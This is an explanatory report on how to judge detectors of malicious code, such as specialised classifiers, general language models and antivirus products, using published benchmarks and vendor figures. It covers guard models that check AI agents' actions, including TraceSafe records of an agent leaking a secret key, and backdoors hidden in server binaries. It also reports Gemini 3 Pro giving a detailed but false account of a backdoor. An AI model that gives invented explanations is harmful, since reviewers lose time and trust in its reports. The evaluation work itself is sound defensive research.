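Dahiya and colleagues conclude that security needs specialised models, but another experiment in their paper is good evidence that better instructions also help. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for 118 known vulnerabilities in five running web applications. It found 17 with only its built-in functions and 36 with a browser and a tool for intercepting web traffic. With the same two tools and SuperIntel's detailed testing procedures, it found 83.

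In a fourth set-up, an ordinary program checked the evidence for each finding. Claude Code found 68 vulnerabilities in this set-up, and SuperIntel's own models found a similar number. SuperIntel also built the five applications, so its procedures may suit them unusually well. Still, a comparison that gave the general model no procedures would not have shown most of what it could do.

The paper's summary gives the general models' coverage as 4–8% without outside tools and 10–19% with them, but these counts give higher figures of 14% and 31% across all five applications. The summary's upper figures match the combined results for just two of the applications.

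### BinaryAudit and false alarms

Two detectors can find about the same number of attacks but raise very different numbers of false alarms. BinaryAudit, a benchmark from the company Quesma, shows this clearly, although it includes no specialised classifier. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added backdoors to open-source server programs and compiled them, as described in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*. A backdoor is hidden code that gives an attacker access, for example by running any command sent in a particular web request. AI agents examined the compiled programs with two reverse-engineering tools, Ghidra and Radare2. In most tasks, an agent had to report the backdoor and give the address of the function that contained it.

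Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* lists two models as having the best trade-offs between detection and false alarms:

| Model | Backdoors found | Clean programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, highest reasoning setting | 46% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49% | 17% |

Gemini leads on detection, but the benchmark has only 33 tasks, so a gap of three percentage points represents at most about one task. The gap in false alarms matters much more, because if one program in 1,000 had a backdoor, only about 0.3% of Gemini's alerts would be correct.

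Suppose a vendor's classifier found 47% of the backdoors and flagged 10% of clean programs. The vendor could accurately say that the classifier detects about as many backdoors as the best general models, but for most buyers it would be better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and worse than GPT-5.2-Codex.

GPT-5.2-Codex's false-positive rate of 0% would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 9%, even if all 33 tasks had been clean programs. Grabowski and colleagues want a false-positive rate below 0.001% for practical malware detection. The rate across all the models they tested was 28%.

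#### Reasoning settings and model versions

Changing the reasoning setting can affect a score more than switching models. GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% of the backdoors at the highest setting and 9% without it. GPT-5.4 found 2% without a raised setting, 14% at "high" and 18% at "xhigh". A vendor whose classifier found 30% could therefore report a large win over GPT-5.2-Codex or a clear loss to it, depending on the setting, and name the model correctly in both cases.

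Scores also go out of date quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, found 21% of the backdoors, while Gemini 3 Pro, released eight months later, found 44%. But GPT-5.4 did much worse than the older GPT-5.2-Codex, even with both at the highest setting, so an evaluator can't assume that the latest model is the strongest one to compare a classifier against.

Researchers often compare their classifiers with models that are no longer current. *UniGuard* (October 2026), a paper about a small guard model, uses GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to represent proprietary models, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were already available. Much of the evidence on malicious packages comes from the even older GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on malicious npm files, but they were measuring the effect of their preprocessing, not comparing the model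 with trained classifiers.

### Thirteen models on malicious Python packages

The evaluation by Ryan and colleagues shows how much a general model's score can depend on its prompt. They tested each of their 13 models with five prompting strategies. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a few-shot prompt adds some solved examples. Chain of thought has the model write out intermediate reasoning, tree of thoughts has it explore several lines of reasoning, and self-consistency takes the most common of several answers. The table gives the F1 scores of five models, all run with the temperature (which controls how much answers vary) set to zero.

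| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain of thought | Tree of thoughts | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Phi-4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

With the zero-shot prompt, Gemma 4 had a perfect score and Phi-4 scored 0.15. With tree of thoughts, Gemma 4 scored 0.15 and Phi-4 scored 0.82. Qwen3 Coder scored 0.00 with self-consistency, but 1.00 with the same method at a higher temperature. A specialised classifier with an F1 of 0.80 would beat nearly every model in the table on some prompts and lose to the same model on others.

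More elaborate prompts didn't generally help. Averaged over all models, the zero-shot prompt had the highest F1, 0.74, and the few-shot prompt had the lowest, 0.23. But Lopatkin and colleagues cite a study by Ibiyo and colleagues in which few-shot prompting reached 97% accuracy on files from Python packages. The examples in the prompt, the model or the test set could explain the difference, so a reader can't judge whether a baseline was good from the label "few-shot" alone.

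These scores are also uncertain because the sample was small. Ryan and colleagues assembled 4,070 packages, but the detection results cover only one file from each of 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages. A perfect score on that sample is consistent with a recall as low as 74% and a false-positive rate of up to about 3%. The harmless packages were also among the shortest in the collection, at 20 to 260 lines, so the results don't show how the models would handle large packages.

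The models may not have judged the same packages. An F1 of 0.92 appears many times in the results, but no combination of errors on a test set with 10 malicious packages produces that score. Some runs must have left packages out, perhaps because some responses failed or were in the wrong format. If different models skipped different packages, the first premise of the usual argument is false.

Two of the 13 models, Qwen3 Coder and Devstral Small, specialise in programming. They had an average F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.59 for the 11 general models, and Ryan and colleagues conclude that specialised code training doesn't improve detection. GPT-4.1 accounts for much of that gap, and without it the general models average about 0.54. Training a model to write code is also very different from training a classifier to detect malware, so this result is weak evidence about detectors such as MOLOT.

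### Written rules

A specialised classifier learns from its training examples where the labellers drew the line between allowed and forbidden items, while a prompted model has to infer that line from the prompt alone. Beno measured how much difference this information makes in the related task of checking a coding agent's actions against rules, such as a ban on permanently deleting data.

Most of the models in the study are decision models, which answer questions with probabilities instead of text. Two are small general models from Google, Gemini 3.1 and 3.5 Flash-Lite. In one condition, the models got a one-sentence definition of each rule. In the other, they also got examples of what the rule does and doesn't cover.

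| Model | Recall, definition only | False-positive rate | Recall, with examples | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubQ Snap | 90.4% | 2.17% | 98.3% | 0.64% |
| Jev 1.14 | 89.3% | 2.49% | 98.2% | 0.83% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 69.5% | 0.97% | 92.5% | 1.24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 1.48% | 88.8% | 0.62% |
| Clef Flash | 54.0% | 0.46% | 80.1% | 0.70% |

Adding examples to the definitions raised recall on all 23 models that Beno tested both ways, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and lowered the false-positive rate on 21. SubQ Snap's recall was 21 points higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's when both had only definitions, and about six points higher when both also had examples. But Gemini with examples beat SubQ Snap without them on both recall and false positives, so an evaluator can reverse the ranking by giving one model fuller instructions.

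Three strong models kept nearly all of the gain when Beno wrote the same boundaries as ordinary paragraphs instead of examples, so the additional information probably mattered more than its format. Beno also acknowledges that some misses with the short definitions may have come from reasonable, narrower readings of the rules. The labels followed a more detailed rulebook, which the short definitions didn't fully convey.

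The exact figures warrant caution because the actions are synthetic, language models labelled them, and Beno's company makes the policy engine that uses these models. A follow-up on 16 new scenarios nevertheless found higher recall for 22 of the 23 models.

### Missing information

A detector also needs to receive the evidence. When Beno kept only the first 16 kilobytes of longer actions, recall fell by 9 to 39 percentage points for 19 of 21 models. Ten of them fell from 100% to 65.2%. The test had only 20 such actions, but the identical drop suggests that these ten models failed because the evidence was missing, and that switching between them would not have helped.

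*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 general models with 7 specialised guards on records of AI agents using tools. The general models appear to do better, and the paper concludes that they do so consistently. Chen and colleagues made the unsafe records by editing successful ones, for example by having the agent send a secret key to a weather service. These records cover 12 risks, some of which are security threats, but others are technical mistakes, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist.

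Which type of model scores higher, and by how much, depends on what each model received. On a Taiwanese technology site, tdoh_ray (2026) gives the scores for several set-ups in *Day 28｜TraceSafe 的評測設計*, a close reading of the paper. The last column averages recall and the share of harmless records that the model passed, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Model and set-up | Recall | False-positive rate | Average |
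|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, safe or unsafe | 86.4% | 83.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, safe or unsafe | 82.4% | 85.5% | 48.4% |
| Llama Guard (8B), safe or unsafe | 19.2% | 2.5% | 58.4% |
| Granite Guardian (8B), safe or unsafe | 13.6% | 1.3% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, with rules, tool list and risk groups | 83.2% | 16.1% | 83.6% |

When the models had to answer "safe" or "unsafe" without added rules, the two guards had higher average scores than the two general models. But none of the four was useful, because the general models flagged nearly everything and the guards flagged almost nothing.

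Qwen3-14B did much better in a different set-up, in which it chose between "benign" and four groups of risks. But it also received rules, the subject area and a list of the available tools. As tdoh_ray points out, six of the 12 risks can't be fully judged without the tool definitions, which the guards' prompts didn't include. For instance, a model can't be sure that a tool doesn't exist without seeing the list.

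The results therefore show that a general model can use rules and context well, but they don't show that a guard given the same information would do worse. Testing that would require running the same models on the same records with and without the tool list.

Chen and colleagues also found that performance on their benchmark correlated strongly (0.79) with performance on structured-data tasks, but hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules). A guard's good results on ordinary chat messages may therefore be weak evidence of how well it reads an agent's records.

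### When general models win

Guo and colleagues compared how well language-model detectors, trained classifiers and rule-based scanners detected malicious code in the same 13,708 npm packages. Among the detectors below, general models came both first and last.

| Detector | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | GPT-4.1 mini with retrieved reports | 98.2% | 93.8% | 0.960 |
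| GuardDog | Rules | 97.0% | 89.9% | 0.933 |
| SAP (XGBoost) | Trained classifier | 94.5% | 83.5% | 0.887 |
| ProfMal | Trained classifier | 97.6% | 77.5% | 0.863 |
| CEREBRO | Trained classifier | 99.2% | 58.8% | 0.739 |
| SocketAI | GPT-4.1 mini, code only | 98.2% | 44.4% | 0.612 |

A vendor comparing a trained classifier with a general model could use either SocketAI or IntelGuard as the baseline and describe it as "GPT-4.1 mini". All three trained classifiers would beat SocketAI and lose to IntelGuard, so the choice of baseline would determine whether the vendor could report a win.

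SocketAI's developers reported an F1 of 97% on 5,115 npm packages, according to Lopatkin and colleagues. Guo and colleagues tested their own reconstruction of SocketAI, using GPT-4.1 mini, on different packages, and found that a limit of 20 files per package made it skip some malicious code. Any of these differences could have contributed to the 36-point gap. Developers often report better results than independent testers do, but a competitor's reconstruction can also understate a method's performance.

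The trained classifiers had disadvantages too. Two other versions of SAP were trained on only 102 malicious packages, while IntelGuard used a knowledge base made from more than 8,000 reports. IntelGuard may also have benefited from reports written after some of the attacks. The result is good evidence that a general model with relevant information can outperform these classifiers, but it doesn't show that such a model would outperform classifiers trained on as much information.

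A buyer can use both kinds. The best combination of tools in the study had an F1 of 0.970, about 0.01 higher than IntelGuard alone.

General models have also beaten guards at judging the behaviour of AI agents. In *StepGuard* (2026), the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B averaged about 82 out of 100 on both measures across three sets of complete agent records. ProGuard, the best of three guards, averaged 58 on one measure and 33 on the other. However, Llama Guard 3 scored higher than Qwen on both measures in one of the two tests where models judged single steps. Qwen has about 50 times as many parameters as these guards, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of size and specialisation.

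### Cost and latency

The strongest practical argument for specialised classifiers is that they can be fast and inexpensive enough to check every package. In tests by Guo and colleagues, SAP took 9.6 seconds per package, while SocketAI took 146 because it queries its language model many times. Keeping up with the roughly 30,600 daily releases on npm would take about three or four copies of SAP or 52 of SocketAI. One copy of GuardDog, which uses rules and took 2.6 seconds per package, would be just enough.

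A design like MOLOT's trains a small model on labels from large models. A company then pays to run the large models once, during training, instead of for every package, but the small model will also learn the large models' mistakes.

Much of the difference in speed comes from how long a model reasons. In the comparison by Dahiya and colleagues, these were the average times per function:

| Model | Average time |
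|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 1.2 seconds |
| Defense-LLM | 2.3 seconds |
| Codex 5.3 | 21.9 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0 seconds |

GPT-5.4 was faster than Defense-LLM, the specialised model, but was the least accurate. Defense-LLM ran on SuperIntel's own hardware, while the general models' times include network delays and waiting at the provider. A few slow answers also raised some averages, but Codex 5.3's median time of 13.1 seconds was still more than six times Defense-LLM's 2.0 seconds.

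Beno's figures also show why a buyer needs to compare particular products. Jev 1.14 had a median response time of 0.12 seconds and cost $0.46 per thousand requests. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a general model, took 1.4 seconds and cost $2.03. But Solar Decide, another decision model, was less accurate than Gemini, and also slower and more expensive, at 6.7 seconds and $4.27.

At $0.46 per thousand requests, checking Cloudflare's 3.5 billion daily scripts would cost about $1.6 million a day, which helps explain why companies use cascades.

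### Stable scores and private deployment

A fixed classifier that a company runs on its own computers should give the same code the same score until the company changes the classifier, but a provider can change a hosted model without notice. In Beno's study, recall on two decision models changed by 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points when identical requests were sent two weeks apart, and another provider retired a model before the study was finished. A company that uses a hosted detector therefore has to keep checking that its threshold still works.

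Running a detector locally also protects confidential code. Grabowski and colleagues point out that some organisations can't upload proprietary programs to a cloud service. They also expect attackers to adapt malware until public models no longer detect it. They think many defenders will therefore use private models trained for malware detection, which attackers can't easily test against.

These are advantages of any local model, specialised or not. A company can also run an open-weight general model on its own hardware, such as Gemma 4 31B, which scored perfectly with the zero-shot prompt in the small test by Ryan and colleagues.

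### Context, new rules and explanations

General models are more flexible because a company can add a rule in plain language and the model can apply it the same day, without new training data. Beno needed this flexibility because his customers write their own rules. A trained classifier may still be better if the task stays the same and there are enough labelled examples. Beno cites a study by Rafe and Das in which trained classifiers could outperform decision models under those conditions.

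A general model can also use evidence from outside the code, as BewAIre does, but only if it has access to that evidence. Ryan and colleagues asked their models to identify 47 specific signs of malice. The models missed 75% of the cases in which a package's name misspelled that of a popular one, and 60% of those with a suspicious author. The researchers explain that recognising these signs requires download statistics or an author's history, and the models had neither.

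Broad knowledge of software can also lead a model to mistake malicious code for a normal feature. Grabowski and colleagues added seven lines to the network program dnsmasq that run any command an attacker sends in a certain message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the function and the command call, but it didn't check where the command came from and decided the code was probably a normal dnsmasq feature that runs scripts.

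Written explanations can save a reviewer time if they are correct. In the study by Ryan and colleagues, the models were much better at detecting malicious packages than at explaining them. With each model's best settings, the average F1 was 0.91 for detection but 0.52 for naming the specific signs of malicious code. Of about 50,900 usable answers on malicious packages, 92% included at least one correct sign, but only 135 had exactly the right ones. An exact match is a strict standard because a package often has eight or nine signs, but most answers also included signs that weren't there.

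Some explanations are invented. Gemini 3 Pro reported a backdoor in a clean server program and described in detail how an attacker could run commands through one of the program's settings. According to Grabowski and colleagues, the program reads that setting as a number and never runs it. A reviewer would have to examine the program to discover this, so a convincing false explanation could take longer to dismiss than an alert with no explanation.

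## How to check a vendor's published figure

Few buyers can test a detector themselves, so most rely on figures from the company that sells it. If the company publishes the counts behind a percentage, a reader can work out how much that percentage proves.

PkgRadar sells a scanner that checks a company's software dependencies and can stop a build if one looks malicious. In August 2026, PkgRadar's *Accuracy* gave a precision of 100% and a recall of 62.5% on 11,519 packages. PkgRadar keeps changing its rules and its test packages, so a buyer should look for newer figures before relying on these.

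### Zero false alarms on 157 packages

| Group | Number | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 5,033 | 43.7% |
| Harmless | 157 | 1.4% |
| Could not be unpacked | 6,329 | 54.9% |

High precision is almost guaranteed on this collection because only the 157 harmless packages could have produced a false alarm. A recall of 62.5% means about 3,146 correct alerts, so precision would have been 95% even if the scanner had flagged every harmless package as well.

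By the rule of three, zero false alarms among 157 packages is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 1.9%. If one package in 1,000 is malicious, precision at that rate would be about 3%:

precision = 0.625 × 0.001 / (0.625 × 0.001 + 0.019 × 0.999) ≈ 0.03

PkgRadar chose hard negatives, such as security tools and command-line programs that legitimately read credentials. Ordinary packages should cause fewer false alarms, but 157 packages are too few to measure the difference.

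The recall figure leaves out the 6,329 items that PkgRadar couldn't unpack. PkgRadar doesn't say how many of them were malicious or how the scanner handles such items in deployment. If all of them were malicious and the scanner let them through, recall would be about 28%.

PkgRadar's headline precision and recall may also use different thresholds. The scanner rates packages "high", "review" or "low", and by default blocks only those rated "high". The precision figure covers packages the scanner would block, while the recall figure covers packages that its rules "flag". If flagged packages include those rated "review", the scanner blocks fewer than 62.5% of the malicious packages by default.

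### Why the test set is no longer held out

PkgRadar calls its collection "held-out", which normally means developers don't use the test items to build or adjust the detector. But PkgRadar runs every rule change on the collection and doesn't release a change that causes a false alarm there. Every released version therefore has zero false alarms on these packages, whatever its false-positive rate elsewhere.

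Suppose engineers try ten versions of a rule, each of which wrongly flags 1% of harmless packages. Any one version has about a 21% chance of flagging none of the 157 packages. If the versions make unrelated errors, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the ten flags none, and the engineers can release that version with a perfect score. The 1.9% limit assumes that nobody used these packages to select or adjust the rules. If someone did, the true rate could be higher.

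Rerunning old test cases is still good engineering because it prevents known mistakes from returning. To measure accuracy, PkgRadar could freeze its rules, scan packages published afterwards, and report the result before fixing anything.

In a second check, PkgRadar scanned about 3,000 of the 5,000 most downloaded npm packages and rated seven of them "high". It reports that all seven were real compromises from one campaign and names four of them, so outsiders can check part of the claim. The review originally also found two false alarms, both on outdated versions. PkgRadar then corrected the rules and added the two cases to its collection.

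The two original errors are more informative than the later zero because they happened before the correction. If they came from the same 3,000 or so packages, the false-positive rate was about 0.07%, with an upper limit of about 0.21%. At a base rate of one in 1,000 and a recall of 62.5%, precision would be about 48%, or 23% at the upper limit. This is a much better basis for a buyer's estimate than the 157 packages, at least if the company mostly installs popular software.

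PkgRadar deserves credit for publishing enough for these calculations and for reporting a modest recall when it could have advertised a much higher one. In normal use, the scanner also looks packages up in OSV, the source of PkgRadar's malicious samples. If that lookup had been on during the test, the scanner could have caught nearly all of the samples, but the result would not have measured how well it detects new attacks.

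### What a vendor should disclose

The gaps in PkgRadar's account suggest a minimum list for any vendor:

| Disclosure | PkgRadar's account |
|---|---|
| Counts of malicious and harmless items | Complete |
| Sources and dates of the samples | Names OSV as the source of the malicious samples and explains how it chose the harmless ones, but gives no dates |
| Threshold | Clear for precision, unclear for recall |
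| Unit of scoring | Counts malicious "releases", harmless "packages" and unreadable "artifacts", and doesn't say how many releases belong to the same campaign |
| Undecided items | Gives their number, but not their labels or how the scanner treats them |
| Competitors' settings | Not applicable, since these figures include no competitors |
| Who ran the test | PkgRadar |

When a vendor ranks its tool against competitors, the settings used for the competitors' tools matter. The published comparison for Atomdrift (2026), an open-source scanner, is unusually detailed. It uses 196 malicious samples, with a median age of eight hours, and 196 harmless ones. Atomdrift detected 75.0% of the malware and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the harmless samples. VirusTotal detected 59.2% of the malware, counting an alert from any one of its engines as a detection, and GuardDog detected 16.8%, counting a risk score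 of 5 or more.

GuardDog caught 89.9% of malicious packages in the npm benchmark by Guo and colleagues. GuardDog's threshold and the age of the malware could explain part of the difference from Atomdrift's figure. Atomdrift's scoring could also explain part of it, because it counts a sample as missed if a tool returns an error or isn't designed for that kind of file. This is reasonable for a buyer who wants one tool for everything, but it understates how well a specialised tool works on the files it is designed for. Atomdrift states the rule, so readers can take it into account.

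Atomdrift's default threshold is supposed to produce 25 confident false alarms per 100 million harmless files. In the test, it produced confident false alarms on about two of 196 harmless samples (1.0%), roughly 40,000 times the intended rate. The harmless samples may be unusually difficult, or each may contain many files, but a buyer shouldn't expect the intended rate without further evidence.

### Open samples and public subsets

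The most direct way to make a figure checkable is to publish the test. Chainguard's *Taming bad Python packages* describes a benchmark dataset for comparing Python malware detectors. With the same samples and labels, another team can rerun a detector, dispute a label or try a different threshold.

But developers can also use an open test to improve their products. In *Analysis of 5000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*, SafeDep set out to create a benchmark for its scanning engine, and it writes that the results help it fine-tune the engine. This is a sensible use of the data, but a later score on the same packages would no longer show how the engine handles unfamiliar ones.

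A vendor that publishes only part of its test set can keep the rest for future tests. Outsiders can then check only the result on the public part, as with MOLOT. The public part supports the full result only if the vendor drew it at random, and outsiders can't verify that it did.

### Withheld labels

AWS publishes all the samples in its Deception Benchmark, which tests for vulnerable code, but keeps the labels secret. It says that publishing them would turn the benchmark into a memorisation exercise. Developers run their own systems on the samples and submit the verdicts, and AWS calculates the score. AWS also mixes 5,127 unscored samples in with the scored ones to make the test harder to optimise for.

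Repeated submissions can still reveal labels if the test's owner reports exact scores. When a developer changes one verdict and resubmits, the accuracy rises by about 0.01 percentage points if the new verdict is correct, falls by the same amount if it is wrong, and stays the same if the sample isn't scored. The owner can prevent this by rounding scores and limiting the number of submissions.

AWS receives only the detector's verdicts, so it can't easily tell whether they came from the product on sale, a special version or a person who read the code. Outsiders also have to trust AWS's labels. AWS has a commercial interest in the results, since its own Nova 2 Lite is one of the 12 models it tested. That model came ninth with the proof-of-exploit prompt, so the ranking shows no sign of favouritism.

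This method would be hard to use with known malicious packages, because a developer could find the labels by looking up the packages in OSV. It works better with code written for the test, as in AWS's benchmark, or with attacks that nobody has reported yet.

### How antivirus testers handle false alarms

An independent tester can obtain the product, choose the samples and run the test without vendor control. Antivirus companies have long faced such tests. According to AV-Comparatives' *Spotlight on security*, the Austrian laboratory has included harmless files in its public tests since August 2008 so that products can't achieve high protection rates by raising many false alarms.

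AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test March 2026* (2026) reports both kinds of error for 20 products. These are the results for seven of them:

| Product | Malware stopped, of 10,000 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | 9,998 | 19 |
| Kaspersky | 9,997 | 2 |
| Fortect | 9,995 | 10 |
| Microsoft | 9,993 | 3 |
| Malwarebytes | 9,959 | 23 |
| Panda | 9,917 | 54 |
| Trend Micro | 9,909 | 8 |

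F-Secure stopped one more malicious file than Kaspersky but raised 17 more false alarms. AV-Comparatives accounts for false alarms in its awards. Up to 10 have no effect, 11 to 20 lower a product in the top group by one award level, and 21 to 40 lower it by two. A product with more than 40 gets the lowest level, however much malware it stops. F-Secure therefore gets a lower award than Kaspersky, and one more false alarm would have lowered Fortect by a level too.

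F-Secure and Fortect both use the Avira detection engine, yet one raised almost twice as many false alarms as the other. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) attributes such differences to factors such as settings, additional engines and lists of approved files. An accuracy figure for an engine may therefore not apply to every product that uses it.

The same report lists each false alarm by product and describes how vendors dispute them. Some argue that a file is too new, that few of their customers use it or that other antivirus engines flag it too. AV-Comparatives usually rejects these arguments because the same faulty rule could later block a widely used program. But it excludes cracks, licence-key generators and other highly questionable tools from the count, so the results don't show how products treat some of the hardest cases.

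Neither report gives the number of harmless files tested, so readers can't calculate a false-positive rate or estimate precision, though they can still compare the products. Ten false alarms would be a 1% rate on 1,000 files but 0.001% on a million. AV-Comparatives considers only the relative numbers meaningful, because no complete collection of legitimate software exists.

The protection rates are also a poor guide to how the products handle attacks that are only hours old. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting malware at the beginning of February and tested the products in early March with their latest updates. Vendors therefore had about a month to add detection for even the newest samples, which probably helps explain why all 20 products stopped more than 99% of them.

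### Who pays for independent tests

Vendors pay for part of this testing. According to AV-Comparatives' *Funding*, vendors can enter products in its public test series for free, but they can also buy consultancy after a test and a licence to use the laboratory's logos. The laboratory also receives public subsidies, and it labels commissioned tests with the customer's name. A vendor with a poor result has little reason to buy a logo, so the laboratory has some financial interest in good results, although this doesn't show that it favours anyone.

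The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include vendors and testers, addresses such conflicts through disclosure. Its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) requires testers to publish their funding, conflicts of interest, methods, test dates and the product versions tested. They must also disclose whether the customer who commissioned a test chose the samples. Participating vendors must tell the tester about important differences between the tested version and the one they sell. AMTSO calls a version made to do especially well in tests a "golden sample".

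A test can follow AMTSO's standard without reporting a false-positive rate, because the standard doesn't require that disclosure. AMTSO also states that the standard doesn't assure the accuracy of results. AMTSO's *Documents* lists separate guidelines on false-positive testing, which were written in 2010 and are now archived.

AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026) is based on AMTSO's template. AVLab confirms that each sample is malicious by running it for nine minutes on an unprotected computer, but the plan doesn't describe any test on harmless files. A program that blocked every file would therefore qualify for the top certificate, which requires a score of 99.6% (99% until 2025).

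Under the same plan, vendors can dispute results after receiving the logs. If both sides agree, AVLab may remove the disputed samples, withhold the product's results or publish them without its name. Removing a sample that wasn't malicious is correct, but removals can change which products get a certificate. A product that missed five of 500 samples would score 99.0%, or 99.8% if AVLab removed four of those five. Readers need to know how many samples the tester removed and how many products dropped out.

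Some vendors also restrict testing. Sophos, itself an antivirus vendor, calls on other vendors to remove "arbitrary and excessive restrictions" on testing products and publishing factual results. It also wants reports to name the vendors that declined to take part.

### Why vendors keep samples private

Vendors have legitimate reasons not to publish everything they test on. Malware samples are dangerous to distribute, and harmless samples may contain customers' confidential code. Competitors could also train on a collection that took years to build.

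Publishing the samples that a detector misses could help attackers. Similarly, AV-Comparatives notes that vendors keep some of their detection technology on their own servers so that malware authors can't adapt to it quickly. Disclosure could also help vendors unfairly influence test results, so AMTSO tells testers to explain why their samples are relevant without giving enough detail to allow this.

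A vendor can publish sample counts, date ranges, thresholds and its treatment of undecided items without releasing any code, so none of these reasons applies to them.

The reasons for withholding samples are also weak when the samples are public. PkgRadar could list the names and versions of its 5,033 malicious releases, because public advisories already identify them. If its 157 harmless packages come from public registries, it could list those too. Competitors could then tune their scanners to these packages, but PkgRadar already tunes its own scanner to them.
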